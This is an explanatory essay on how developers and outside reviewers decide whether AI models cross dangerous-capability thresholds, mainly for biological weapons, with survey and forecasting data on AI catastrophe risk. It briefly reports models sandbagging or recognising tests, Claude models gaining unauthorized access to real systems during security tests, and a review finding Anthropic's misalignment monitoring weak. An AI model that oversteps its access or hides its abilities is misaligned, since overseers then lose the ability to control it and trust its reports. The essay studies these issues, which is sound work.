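A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The *System Card* that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 shows how testers decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

Experts start by describing a route to harm. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a person with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, tries to make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. Such a project has many steps, most of which can fail, so one alarming answer from a chatbot proves little. The testers want to know whether the model could help someone through all of the steps.

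Experts can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose tasks that resemble parts of the process and can be scored. Mythos 5.1 had to plan long virology projects, answer questions about laboratory images, and design pieces of DNA that would get past suppliers' checks for dangerous orders. Such tasks can overstate or understate a model's ability. In the DNA test, the automatic scoring may reject designs that would work and accept others that would never produce a working virus. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of ten pathogens in that test, which Anthropic plans to drop.

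The testers then try to draw out the model's best performance. The public version refuses many of these tasks, so Anthropic ran several tests on a version without safeguards. It also gave its human testers web search and research tools to use with that version. Even the version without safeguards occasionally refused or did worse than it could have. A low score could always mean that the testers didn't try hard enough or that the model recognized the test.

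Skill at using the model matters too. Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

On the questions about laboratory images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and human experts averaged 0.22, but a wide margin in an exam may not carry over to practical work. In one exercise closer to such work, teams of biologists and AI specialists had the model and 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the generalists' missing expertise. Because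 no team worked without the model, the exercise could not measure how much it helped. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without it, but people can misjudge how much a tool has helped them.

Testers also need a margin, because users may find better prompts and tools after testing. Suppose a model scores 0.72 on a test where 0.80 would be dangerous, and earlier models gained up to 0.10 in the months after release. The developer should already treat the new model as dangerous. On Anthropic's two long virology tasks, a score above 0.80 counts as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model has passed the threshold for known weapons, so it assumes this one has.

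The last step is to decide on safeguards. Anthropic uses filters that check conversations as they happen, rewards people who report ways around them, and protects the model against theft. It also releases the same model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks the riskiest biology, while only people and organizations Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos 5.1, which has looser limits. This arrangement would be close to the laboratories-only rule in the invented vote on virology. Anthropic judges the remaining risk low but not negligible.

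### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

A written test can't show whether a beginner could carry out a model's advice by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI.

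Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They produced a type of virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus:

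| Completed all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people succeeded with AI and five without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time.

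The other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

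The trial also suggests that asking people what a model can do can be misleading. Between the second week and the eighth, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced of its help. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A survey of the participants without AI would have given more alarming results than a survey of those who had used it for the work.

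Specialists also predicted badly. They and the superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, expected AI to more than double the completion rate, and their forecasts were far too high for both groups in the trial. More forecasts would not have corrected this mistake, but the trial did.

These results are not very reassuring about today's models. The participants used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. An average across beginners also can't show what the most talented or persistent could do with more time. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, which made success easier than it would be for someone working in secret.

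The trial also doesn't settle how much help is too much. OpenAI's threshold refers to "meaningful" help for novices, and specialists have not agreed on what that means. Making people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each task might matter much more if thousands try than if almost nobody does.

### How Anthropic classified its 2026 models

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing a new type.

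Anthropic has classified its models consistently but with varying confidence. It treated Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It put Opus 5 in the same position and later treated Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too.

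Anthropic decided in September that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2, because it produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only experts would catch. The company still kept the wider biology restrictions it had chosen for Mythos 5. This was sensible, because a mistaken classification does less damage if the safeguards don't depend on it.

Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again decided that it was below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of another 16-hour exercise. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than three out of ten for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what higher number would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would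 give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Simple arithmetic supports his doubt. Suppose a project has five steps, all of which must succeed. A team with a 50 percent chance at each step will complete the project about 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent per step, the figure is 33 percent, and at 95 percent it is 77 percent. Real projects allow second attempts, and their steps aren't independent, but a model that improves steadily at each step can still become dangerous rather suddenly.

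### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

At present, the developer decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 itself and made the final decision, with contributions from outside evaluators. OpenAI's leadership also makes the final decision on its models. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and runs early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches one. All three companies define their thresholds in words such as "meaningful" or "significant", so a test score alone never determines whether a model has crossed one.

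Developers can also change how a threshold is defined. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 threshold used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic rewrote it to require that a model be able to replace a world-leading specialist, and described the change as a clarification. The new threshold is more precise but looks harder to reach. A model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers, as Anthropic believed an unprotected Mythos 5 could, might have crossed the old one.

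The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets rules for how companies make these decisions but largely leaves the decisions to them. Signing is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

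For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must explain how it will judge whether the risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards, and go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. The Code does not set a maximum acceptable probability of an epidemic. It generally requires independent outside evaluators too, but makes exceptions, such as when a company can't find qualified ones. From August 2026, the AI Act allows the European Commission, which reads the company's reasoning, to fine developers of these models.

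Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with the Code and with California's law on advanced AI, and its assessment of harmful manipulation shows how much discretion a company keeps. In simulated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier for this risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but they are also reasons to build a better test before release, which a company under commercial pressure may be slow to do.

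### Outside reviews of the experts' work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed several of Anthropic's safety arguments in 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. They tentatively agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because training or safeguards had made them safe. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing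 from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded.

An argument that models are safe because their capabilities are limited gets weaker with each new model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study from November, measured the length of task that models complete half the time, in the hours a skilled person would need. For software tasks, that length has reached up to 27 hours and is doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend continued for another year, it would reach roughly 270 hours. Experts who find that models are too limited to cause a catastrophe may therefore need to test again every few months.

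METR's tests are also becoming too easy to measure the most capable models. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization, and once a model outscores all of them, the comparison no longer shows how capable it is. Testers can write longer tasks, but people have to complete them first to provide a baseline. Having two specialists complete each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, or about a year and a half for one full-time employee, and the models would change several times in that period.

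Judgment is harder to score because it can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses resemble the ones that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, so the abilities that matter most for new weapons are among the hardest to measure. In an independent assessment of the CB-2 decision, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic depends on tests that take a lot of human work.

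Automated AI research poses a similar problem. Anthropic's best task-based tests of it have become too easy (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), so the company relies more on estimates of how much AI is speeding up its own work. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, partly because it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. Mowshowitz reports that METR later estimated the acceleration at about 1.9 times, and potentially as much as three. He thinks Anthropic should have judged that Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold. The estimate is so uncertain that the difference between 1.9 and 2 means very little.

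METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

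These arrangements leave a serious conflict of interest. A developer that finds its model over a threshold may have to pay for stronger safeguards, turn customers away or delay a release. That developer also writes the threshold, chooses most of the tests and controls much of what outsiders see. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for automated research and for new chemical and biological weapons. A company can make such changes in good faith and still unknowingly favor definitions that keep its models below the threshold.

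In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*), and it downgraded its February verdict. The company deserves credit for disclosing the lapse, but the lapse is a reason to doubt any assessment that assumes the safeguards are working.

Closer access should help outside experts judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. For the October review, METR's reviewers had worked only from the company's report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing.

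However, access is not enough if experts don't know how to test for a danger. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She worries that it is too early to talk about auditing companies when they make few claims precise enough for an auditor to check. This seems right for loss of control, but biology is further along, since Hong and colleagues could at least define success and count how many people achieved it.

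### What users can discover after release

Mass use exposes rare failures and unexpected abilities, and it also shows who is asking for what. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. This information helps estimate how many people might misuse a model, and laboratory tests can't supply it. But it came from examining how people had used Claude, and few of those people would have volunteered it in an interview about their values.

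Users are better at noticing when safeguards are too strict. A student who asks how cells divide and gets a refusal knows at once that something is wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August, Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85 percent fewer biology requests to reduce such mistakes, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. This kind of error is fairly safe to correct after release because the harm stops when the filter changes.

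Even a company with complete records can take months to notice dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed the fourth, which happened in January 2026 and was not discovered until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training, and found nothing else as serious. It knew what to look for in that search.

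More users would bring a warning sooner, but they wouldn't reduce the number of people who encounter a dangerous ability before the first warning. If one in 100 people who encounter the ability recognizes and reports it, an average of 100 people will have encountered it by the first report, whether the service has a million users or a billion. The company can then restrict the model, but it can't take back what the others learned. If people have been allowed to download the model, the company can't reliably restrict it either. Releasing the model first to a small group of vetted specialists works better. If half of them would recognize and report the ability, the average falls from 100 people to two.

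## Rare catastrophes: what the public and forecasters say about them

Users and testers can report a danger only after they have encountered it. When a harm is rare but happens repeatedly, a simple formula shows how much reassurance a clean record gives. If the harm has a chance p of occurring in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

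95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

After a million tests without a failure, testers can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below three in a million. But a harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90 percent chance of never appearing in those tests. In a billion conversations with the public, it would occur about 100 times. If the harm is a mistake in a tax calculation and some of the affected users notice it, the company can correct it after a few cases.

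A catastrophe may not allow this. Suppose one conversation in 10 billion would start a deadly epidemic. The first billion conversations would probably pass without incident, and the record would look perfect until the epidemic began. Counting years instead of conversations gives even less reassurance. ChatGPT has been public for four years without causing a global catastrophe. If each year were an independent trial, that record would still be compatible with an annual chance of up to 53 percent (four trials are too few for the 3/n shortcut). Hardly anybody thinks the risk is that high, but the reasons for thinking it is lower have to come from other evidence or arguments.

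For some disasters, researchers can find a longer record elsewhere. In 2022, Jean-Marc Salotti used the history of impacts on the Moon to estimate the chance that an asteroid will cause human extinction in the next century, and got about one in 300 million. Researchers have no similar record of civilizations that built advanced AI.

### How a median can hide a tail risk

A tail risk is a harm that is improbable but so large that it matters to the decision. Since we can learn little about AI's tail risks from experience, a company might ask people to estimate them, and it would then need a rule for combining the estimates. Suppose 100 people estimate the chance that a new model will cause human extinction. Ninety-three answer 0 percent and seven answer 10 percent. The median answer is 0, but the mean is 0.7 percent. With eight billion people alive, a 0.7 percent chance of extinction amounts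 to 56 million deaths on average, but a company that reported only the median would report a risk of zero.

The better choice depends on who the seven are. Even the mean gives them too little weight if they are the only people who have tested the model, and too much if they didn't take the question seriously. The mean is also easy to manipulate, because one person who answers 100 percent among 99 who answer 0 raises it to 1 percent. A company that publishes all the answers and asks the seven for their reasons would learn more than it could from either number.

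An answer of 0 percent is also ambiguous. Some people who give it think extinction is impossible, while others think the chance is too small to bother with, which could mean one in 1,000 or one in a billion. Many surveys avoid this problem by not asking for probabilities, but that makes it even harder to tell how large people think the risk is.

### What people mention and what they fear

Only 6.7 percent of the Claude users in Anthropic's interviews brought up existential risk, but the interviewer did not ask how likely any outcome was. People raised 2.3 concerns on average, so a typical reply could mention unreliable answers and lost jobs without showing what the person thought about extinction.

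Open questions do have an advantage, since they don't suggest answers to respondents. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organization, cites a survey by the Existential Risk Observatory in which about 7 percent of Americans and 11 percent of Dutch respondents included AI when they described threats in their own words. Rethink Priorities wanted to ask such a question in its own large survey but found that open answers would take too much time and money. AI interviewers remove much of that time and expense. The answers can help in deciding what to explain to the public, but they still only measure what people are paying attention to.

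People express many more worries when they see a list. In late 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026). Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, marked each one that concerned them personally, and then rated how worried they were. The most common worries were job loss (64 percent at least somewhat worried), dependence on AI for thinking (56 percent) and misinformation (52 percent). More people worried about misuse, such as crime, surveillance and terrorism, than about AI "going rogue".

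Only the top three harms worried a majority of Americans, but every harm on the list worried at least a quarter. Between a quarter and a half therefore worried about AI going rogue. That is at least about four times the share of Claude users who brought up existential risk unprompted. The two studies questioned different people and defined the danger differently, so prompting may not explain the whole gap. Still, a company that read only the interviews could easily conclude that few people cared about losing control of AI.

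Neither figure is a probability estimate. People can worry more about losing their job than about extinction because they think job loss is more likely, can picture it, or could do something about it. Worry can also be only loosely connected to exposure. The Public Record reports that the people who seemed most dependent on AI were less likely to worry about becoming dependent on it. Only about a fifth of those who worried said that losing access to AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who did not worry.

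Survey results also depend on whom a company asks. Seventy percent of Americans who didn't use AI worried about job loss, compared with 54 percent of those who used it every day at work. The heaviest users, who used AI daily both at work and at home, were less worried than the general public about every harm on the list. Anthropic thinks this probably reflects the outlook of early adopters.

### The 2023 risk-ranking assembly

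The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an attempt to find out which AI risks the public would like testers to measure. A group of 1,000 Americans, matching the population in age, gender, income and region, completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe for the public. OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond to them.

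Participants saw two statements at a time and chose the more important one. They could also add their own. The final pool had 136 statements, 92 from the organizers and 44 from participants. A score based on wins and losses determined the ranking. All of the top five came from participants, which suggests that an open process can improve on the organizers' ideas. The top statement was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, and should not rely on something they don't understand.

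The organizers also sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, understanding and governance came first. Misuse came fourth, the highest of the specific risks, and "advanced AI", which included AI taking over or developing survival instincts, came sixth. Statements against excessive regulation came last by a wide margin.

Participants were choosing what to make sure of, so sixth place does not mean they judged a takeover less likely than misuse. Someone might have put misuse first because it was already happening. The averages also depended on which statements were in each category, and the organizers had written most of the statements. They removed one saying that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL" because they could not act on it. This was reasonable for a project about designing tests, but it excluded the most cautious answer from the vote.

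Perhaps the most useful result was that participants prioritized oversight over any specific risk. Someone who can't tell whether hacking, an epidemic or a takeover is the greatest danger can still sensibly want competent people to look for all three. The assembly also identified reliance on AI as something for specialists to measure, since it had no way to do so itself. Six participants later met with OpenAI, which agreed that reliance needed more thorough evaluation.

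### Why the public and experts rank dangers differently

The psychologist Paul Slovic spent decades showing that it can be too simple to think, as experts often do, that the public worries about the wrong things. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), he, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein reported a survey in which several groups, including members of the League of Women Voters, students and 15 professional risk experts, judged the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while the experts ranked it twentieth, well below cars and smoking.

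The experts' judgments of risk closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year. The public's followed it less closely, and not only because they had the numbers wrong. They were also thinking about the risk of a rare disaster, which an annual average leaves out. The League members and students thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, but their estimates for it rose enormously when the researchers asked about an especially disastrous year.

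In a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic sorted the features that go with high perceived risk into two groups. The first, which he called dread, includes lack of control, potential for catastrophe, and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The second includes being new, hard to observe and poorly understood by science. An AI-assisted epidemic would score high on nearly all of these. A count of expected deaths also doesn't reflect whether people agreed to take the risk, although many would think it worse for a company to expose a million strangers to a danger than for a million climbers to choose it.

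The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied in *The Laws of Fear* (2002) that people often neglect how improbable a vivid danger is, so what looks like a richer set of values may partly be a factual mistake. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that Slovic's features explained only about a fifth of the differences between individuals, and that the high correlations came from averaging many people's answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the studies in 2001 and found little solid evidence that experts and the public judge risks differently. Fifteen experts are also too few to represent a profession.

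Sunstein's objection seems right but incomplete. If a person fears nuclear power because they expect an accident to kill 100,000 people, specialists can check that claim. But someone who accepts the specialists' estimate and still objects to imposing the risk without consent has not made a factual mistake. Asking people only "how worried are you?" mixes their factual beliefs with their views on what risks are acceptable. To learn about risk tolerance, a company would have to give people the best available estimate and then ask what they would accept, but for extinction that estimate may not be very good.

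### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough attempt to obtain such estimates ran from June to October 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological risk. Participants first made forecasts privately, then joined teams, where they explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. Teammates voted for the most useful comments, and the institute paid prizes to the winners.

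Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and an interview with the institute's research director, by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, give the main results. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10 percent of humanity within five years. The institute also put the extinction questions to college graduates it had recruited online:

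| Median estimate for 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | not reported |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% |

Specialists and superforecasters still disagreed widely after months of argument. At the start, the specialists put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 6 percent and the superforecasters put it at 0.5 percent. By the end, the difference had fallen by about half in percentage points, but the specialists' estimate was still about eight times as high. Ezra Karger, the research director, doubted that persuasion had narrowed the difference, since news about AI safety during the tournament might have done so.

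Some of the arguments made no progress, for understandable reasons. Karger recalled specialists who based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who asked why they should trust one philosopher's opinion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when they were unlikely to be proved wrong. The people most concerned about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how much AI risk other participants would predict.

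The specialists were not a random sample of their professions. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk unusually seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People who expected a high risk from AI also tended to expect a high risk from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so their forecasts may partly have reflected a general belief about how fragile the world is.

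The institute then tried a smaller project with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed even more. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.1 percent. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments fairly well, but their estimates barely converged. They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The best question would have narrowed the roughly 25-point gap by only about one point, on average.

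Despite those differing figures, both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (the concerned group put the chance at 88 percent and the skeptics at 90 percent). The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next 1,000 years, and the skeptics gave 30 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when the danger would arrive. A developer who hears only that experts disagree 250-fold about AI risk might wrongly conclude that the skeptics see nothing to worry about.

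### Changing the question changed the answer 600,000-fold

At first, the public seemed to have done very well. Its median answers fell between those of the two expert groups, and Karger initially thought the institute could have just asked random people on the internet.

The institute then showed the same people about ten events with known probabilities, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them again for the risk of extinction, this time as "1 in X". Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI fell from 2 percent to one in 30 million. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5 percent to one in 15 million.

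This difference is large enough to reverse almost any policy. In a world of eight billion people, a 2 percent chance of extinction means 160 million deaths on average, while a one-in-30-million chance means about 270. A society that believed the first figure might stop AI development altogether, while one that believed the second would have more urgent dangers. Surveying a billion people would give a very precise answer to either version of the question, but it would not show which answer to believe.

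The lower figure is not necessarily better. When the institute removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. Asking for percentages can make estimates too high, since people rarely use percentages for events less likely than one in 100. Karger tells of an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist and put the chance that AI would cause extinction at about 15 percent.

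Specialists and superforecasters also gave their estimates as percentages, and as of September 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute had not tested whether the other format would change them. In a reply to comments on the institute's announcement, an employee expected the format to affect these groups less than the public, because specialists already had considered views and superforecasters were used to thinking in probabilities. This is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller could still change an estimate 600-fold. Until someone runs the test, there is reason to be somewhat suspicious of the experts' figures too.

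Researchers could test answer formats on dangers with known frequencies by asking some people for the percentage chance of dying in a particular accident and others for a "1 in X" answer, then seeing who comes closer to the truth. Karger said an early study of this kind suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers. An AI interviewer could use such a format with millions of people and check that they understood the difference between one in 1,000 and one in a million. People would then express their beliefs more accurately, but those beliefs might still be wrong.

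### How forecasters did on questions that now have answers

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. In July 2025, an AI system performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and specialists 8.6 percent. On this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists 24.6 percent.

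But specialists had also expected faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology, where progress turned out to be slow. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The specialists' better results on AI may therefore be partly due to a general tendency to expect rapid change, which happened to be right in that field.

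The educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical tournament participant, which would put them at about the third percentile of participants. The median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant. If taking the median helped the public by the same amount, the median forecast of a large crowd would still have been less accurate than a single typical participant's. The median evidently works well for ordinary forecasts, even though it can erase a tail risk.

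Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and another that continued the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. This helps show why a good short-term record is such weak evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year, and one forecaster says 1 percent every year while another says 0. There is about a 90 percent chance that nothing will have happened after ten years, and the forecaster who said 0 will then have the better score despite being wrong about the risk.

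Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks such as extinction, so these results can't show whether the superforecasters' 0.38 percent or the specialists' 3 percent is closer to the truth. More questions will have answers in 2030, including some about dangers such as the use of nuclear weapons. But probably no catastrophe will have happened by then, so the forecasts of catastrophe will still be hard to score.

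### Who underestimated AI progress

More recent forecasts have often been too slow as well. In October, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

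Todd also underestimated how fast AI would improve, although he was more bullish than most. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI had reached 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion a year in July.

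This record favors the company leaders, which is evidence against dismissing their predictions as marketing. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic growth or employment. Scoring forecasts early also reveals predictions that were too slow before it reveals those that were too fast. If people predict that AI will do something in 2030, their error is already visible if it happens in 2026, but nobody will know for years if it doesn't happen until 2035.

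Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were close on most tests. For FrontierMath, a mathematics test, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. The exception was Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Cybench tests hacking skill, which a safety team would have more need to forecast accurately than mathematics.

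Forecasts about AI and biology have erred in both directions. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported in July that 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters thought recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. AI had crossed one critical threshold early that year, although most of the experts had not expected it until 2030. Yet specialists and superforecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help the beginners in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. They may have underestimated how soon models would do well in tests while overestimating what people could do with them. Epidemic risk depends on both, so experts who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the danger.

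The same caution applies to extinction. Rapid AI progress should somewhat worry the skeptics in the 22-person project, who expected the danger to come later. But they had already put the chance of extremely capable AI by 2100 at 90 percent, so its early arrival would not settle whether people could control it. The groups disagreed mostly about what would happen after such AI arrived, which benchmarks don't measure.

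The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which should make it easier to see whose forecasts improve. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel has forecast AI's impact on human society by 2040 twice, first in the summer of 2025 and again for the results published in June 2026. Repeating a question shows how much each group's forecasts have changed, but not whether they have become more accurate.

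Experienced researchers can still word a question badly. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, describe an error in how the institute presented one early result. The question involved predicting other people's judgments, not giving the probability of an event. A critic explained the error, and the institute revised its report. This was possible because the institute had published the question's wording, and a company that surveys the public about risk should do the same.

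### Making decisions with unreliable estimates

Karger suggests trying both groups' estimates in a decision and seeing whether the answer changes. Suppose a safeguard would remove one-thousandth of the risk of extinction from AI but would also delay medical research, causing 10,000 deaths. The safeguard would save about 30,000 lives on average if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is right, and 240,000 if the specialists' estimate of 3 percent is right. Both figures are greater than 10,000, so a developer could adopt the safeguard without knowing which group was right.

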